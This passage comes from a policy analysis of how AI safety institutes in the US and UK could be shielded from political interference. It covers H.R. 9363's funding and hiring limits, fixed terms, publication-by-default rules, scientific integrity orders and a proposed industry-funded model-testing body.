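| Governments may not publish companies' information without consent or use it to regulate them | Officials might have had less evidence to use in restricting Anthropic's models. |
| The center has no regulatory power, and the law expires after five years | Nothing. The institute still could not have stopped a release. |

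The director's seat in White House discussions is the bill's most useful protection, since the institute's main problem in 2026 was that more powerful offices acted without it. But the seat would not have helped in the dispute over Anthropic's models because, by Kessler's account, there was no interagency review for the director to attend.

The duties in the bill are closer to the founding mission than those Lutnick listed in June 2025. They again cover radiological and nuclear threats, and they do not include resisting foreign regulation. The bill also expressly allows the director to work with similar institutes abroad, except those of foreign adversaries.

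The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June, after adding work on standards for AI agents, on how models reach their answers, and on trends in AI systems that do AI research. Adding these subjects was also political direction, but the members did it by public vote.

The committee did not settle the budget. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the current amount, but Congress appropriates money separately each year and could provide less. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. At a July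 hearing covered by FedScoop, Obernolte estimated the need at "closer to $100 million a year".

He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on specialist hiring. The bill lets the Commerce Secretary bypass the usual federal pay and hiring rules for no more than 15 technical experts. Even with $100 million, the institute might struggle to match private-sector offers to any experts beyond those 15.

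Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the full House had not voted on H.R. 9363 or any of the ten related AI bills by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine them into one bill for a December vote. On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The bill Vedomosti describes would give the institute $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Obernolte's broader June proposal, covered in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, has the same figures, so the Republicans may mean the combined package and not H.R. 9363 alone.

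There was no public sign of a House vote by 1 December. If Congress does not finish the bill by 3 January, it lapses and must be reintroduced. Its unanimous support in committee suggests that a Democratic House could revive it. The danger is that members will tie it to their harder argument over whether federal rules should override state AI laws. In November, Obernolte's Democratic partner Lori Trahan was rewriting their related bill on frontier models to keep stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the timing and scope of any AI law uncertain.

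In Britain, the minister who redirected the institute had first proposed making it more independent. Kyle told a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that he would legislate to make it an arm's-length body, a public organisation with its own management outside the department. Three months later he changed its name and remit instead, and he left the department without introducing the bill.

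An arm's-length institute would be harder to redirect casually, because a minister would have to deal with a board and perhaps an act of Parliament. The main objection is that the institute would also have less influence on ministers. Jade Leung could advise the prime minister while she was the institute's chief technology officer, whereas the head of an arm's-length agency might wait weeks for a meeting. The institute's independence would also be limited, because ministers would usually still control its budget and choose its chair.

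LabourList's proposal goes further, since it would make the institute a regulator. Companies currently show it unreleased models partly because it cannot forbid anything. If it could, they would have reason to involve their lawyers and share only what the law required. Parliament could make access compulsory, but ministers would then be even keener to control the institute because it would be much more powerful.

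### Fixed terms, longer budgets and publication by default

A fixed term would make long projects easier to start, but it is weak protection unless the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. With such limits, the White House would have needed a lawful reason to remove Burns. It could still have blocked his appointment, and no law could have kept Chris Fall from resigning or forced the government to replace him promptly.

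Such a law could also be challenged as unconstitutional. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. That ruling may not apply to the institute's director, a much lower-ranking official with no power over companies, but a president who wanted to dismiss the director could still challenge the law in court.

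Multi-year funding would protect an institute from annual threats to its budget. It would also help with recruitment, since a scientist is more likely to leave a company for a job that is funded for five years. But the Alan Turing Institute already had a five-year award when Kyle demanded that it turn to defence, so he threatened its funding after that. Longer funding also wouldn't have stopped the White House from giving the US institute 17 tasks at once.

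A rule requiring publication by default would address the June 2026 halt most directly. The institute would have to release each evaluation within, say, 90 days, unless an official gave Congress a signed, written reason for keeping it secret. The rule could cover both Chinese and American models, so that a government could not publish only its rivals' weaknesses.

A rule requiring publication of test results could reduce access to unreleased models, which companies hand over voluntarily. H.R. 9363 instead bars the government from publishing information from companies without their consent. A compromise could let a company check a report for trade secrets but not veto its conclusions. Even then, a director who expected trouble could avoid it by not testing a model at all, which a publication rule would not prevent.

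### Scientific integrity rules

Scientific integrity rules are meant to stop officials from altering or suppressing government research for political reasons. Trump signed an order on the subject on 23 May 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), requires agencies to practise data transparency and restores the scientific integrity policies of his first term. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), defines gold standard science as, among other things, reproducible, open about errors and uncertainties, and free from conflicts of interest.

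Few scientists would disagree with these principles. The institute's later reports on Chinese models, with their many caveats, follow them quite well. Lutnick's mission for the institute fits them less well, because the duty to resist foreign regulation creates a conflict of interest.

The problem is how the order would be enforced. FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), a commentary from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, points out that the order contains nothing to prevent political interference before findings come out. The order also lets a political appointee decide when findings need correcting and discipline the people responsible. The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* defines a "senior appointee" broadly enough to include anyone doing a presidential appointee's job. At NIST that could be Arvind Raman, the acting director,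 who might then have to judge complaints about his own decisions.

Kratsios is also in an awkward position, because the order required his office to write the guidance that agencies follow, and he was reportedly due to supervise senior institute officials. A scientist who thought the White House was suppressing a finding would have to rely on rules from the office of one of her own superiors.

Supporters point to the order's protection for dissent. CEI's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, a statement from a free-market advocacy group, quotes a passage directing agency heads to consider "different or dissenting viewpoints" and protect employees who raise them. The protection could help a scientist who thought a colleague had exaggerated the weaknesses of a Chinese model, but it could also help someone who wanted to keep defending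 a weak result. In 1953 a Commerce official could have defended Harold Weber's tests of AD-X2 as a dissenting viewpoint.

The order would not have prevented the reported halt in publication, since officials could block the institute from releasing a report without disputing anything in it. It could not have protected Burns either. Scientific integrity rules would work better if the agency's political leaders could not dismiss the person enforcing them, such as an inspector outside the department who reports to Congress.

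### A body outside government

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis published his plan for an American standards body on 14 July 2026, after months of talks with the Trump administration, other laboratories and European officials. He told Axios that he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The industry would provide most of the funding, according to the extract in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by standards body* (2026).

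The proposed body would test frontier models before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, though passing the tests could later become a condition for selling in the American market. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*, the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

Hassabis's plan would solve several of the US institute's problems. An industry-funded body could pay enough to hire specialists, and the White House could not easily remove its director. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported a week later that support had grown quickly. By then the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped shape, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy).

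The main objection is that the companies would pay for the tests of their own models. If Jess Ritchie had been one of the Bureau of Standards' funders in 1950, he could have pressured it directly instead of going through a senator. FINRA, the brokerage industry regulator that Hassabis uses as his model, is partly protected from this kind of pressure because a federal commission supervises it and brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong. An AI body that began with voluntary reviews would lack the protection of mandatory membership, and a company with a bad result could threaten to leave and withdraw its funding.

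Among other company leaders, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wants an international forum led by the United States, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Amodei's agency could do much more than the institute to stop a dangerous model. It would also be far more useful to a president who wanted to favour one company or punish another, so it would need stronger protection than H.R. 9363 offers.

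Congress could reduce the companies' influence over a body like the one Hassabis wants by making every large developer pay a levy at a rate fixed in law. A company that disliked a finding could still complain, but it could not withdraw its funding.
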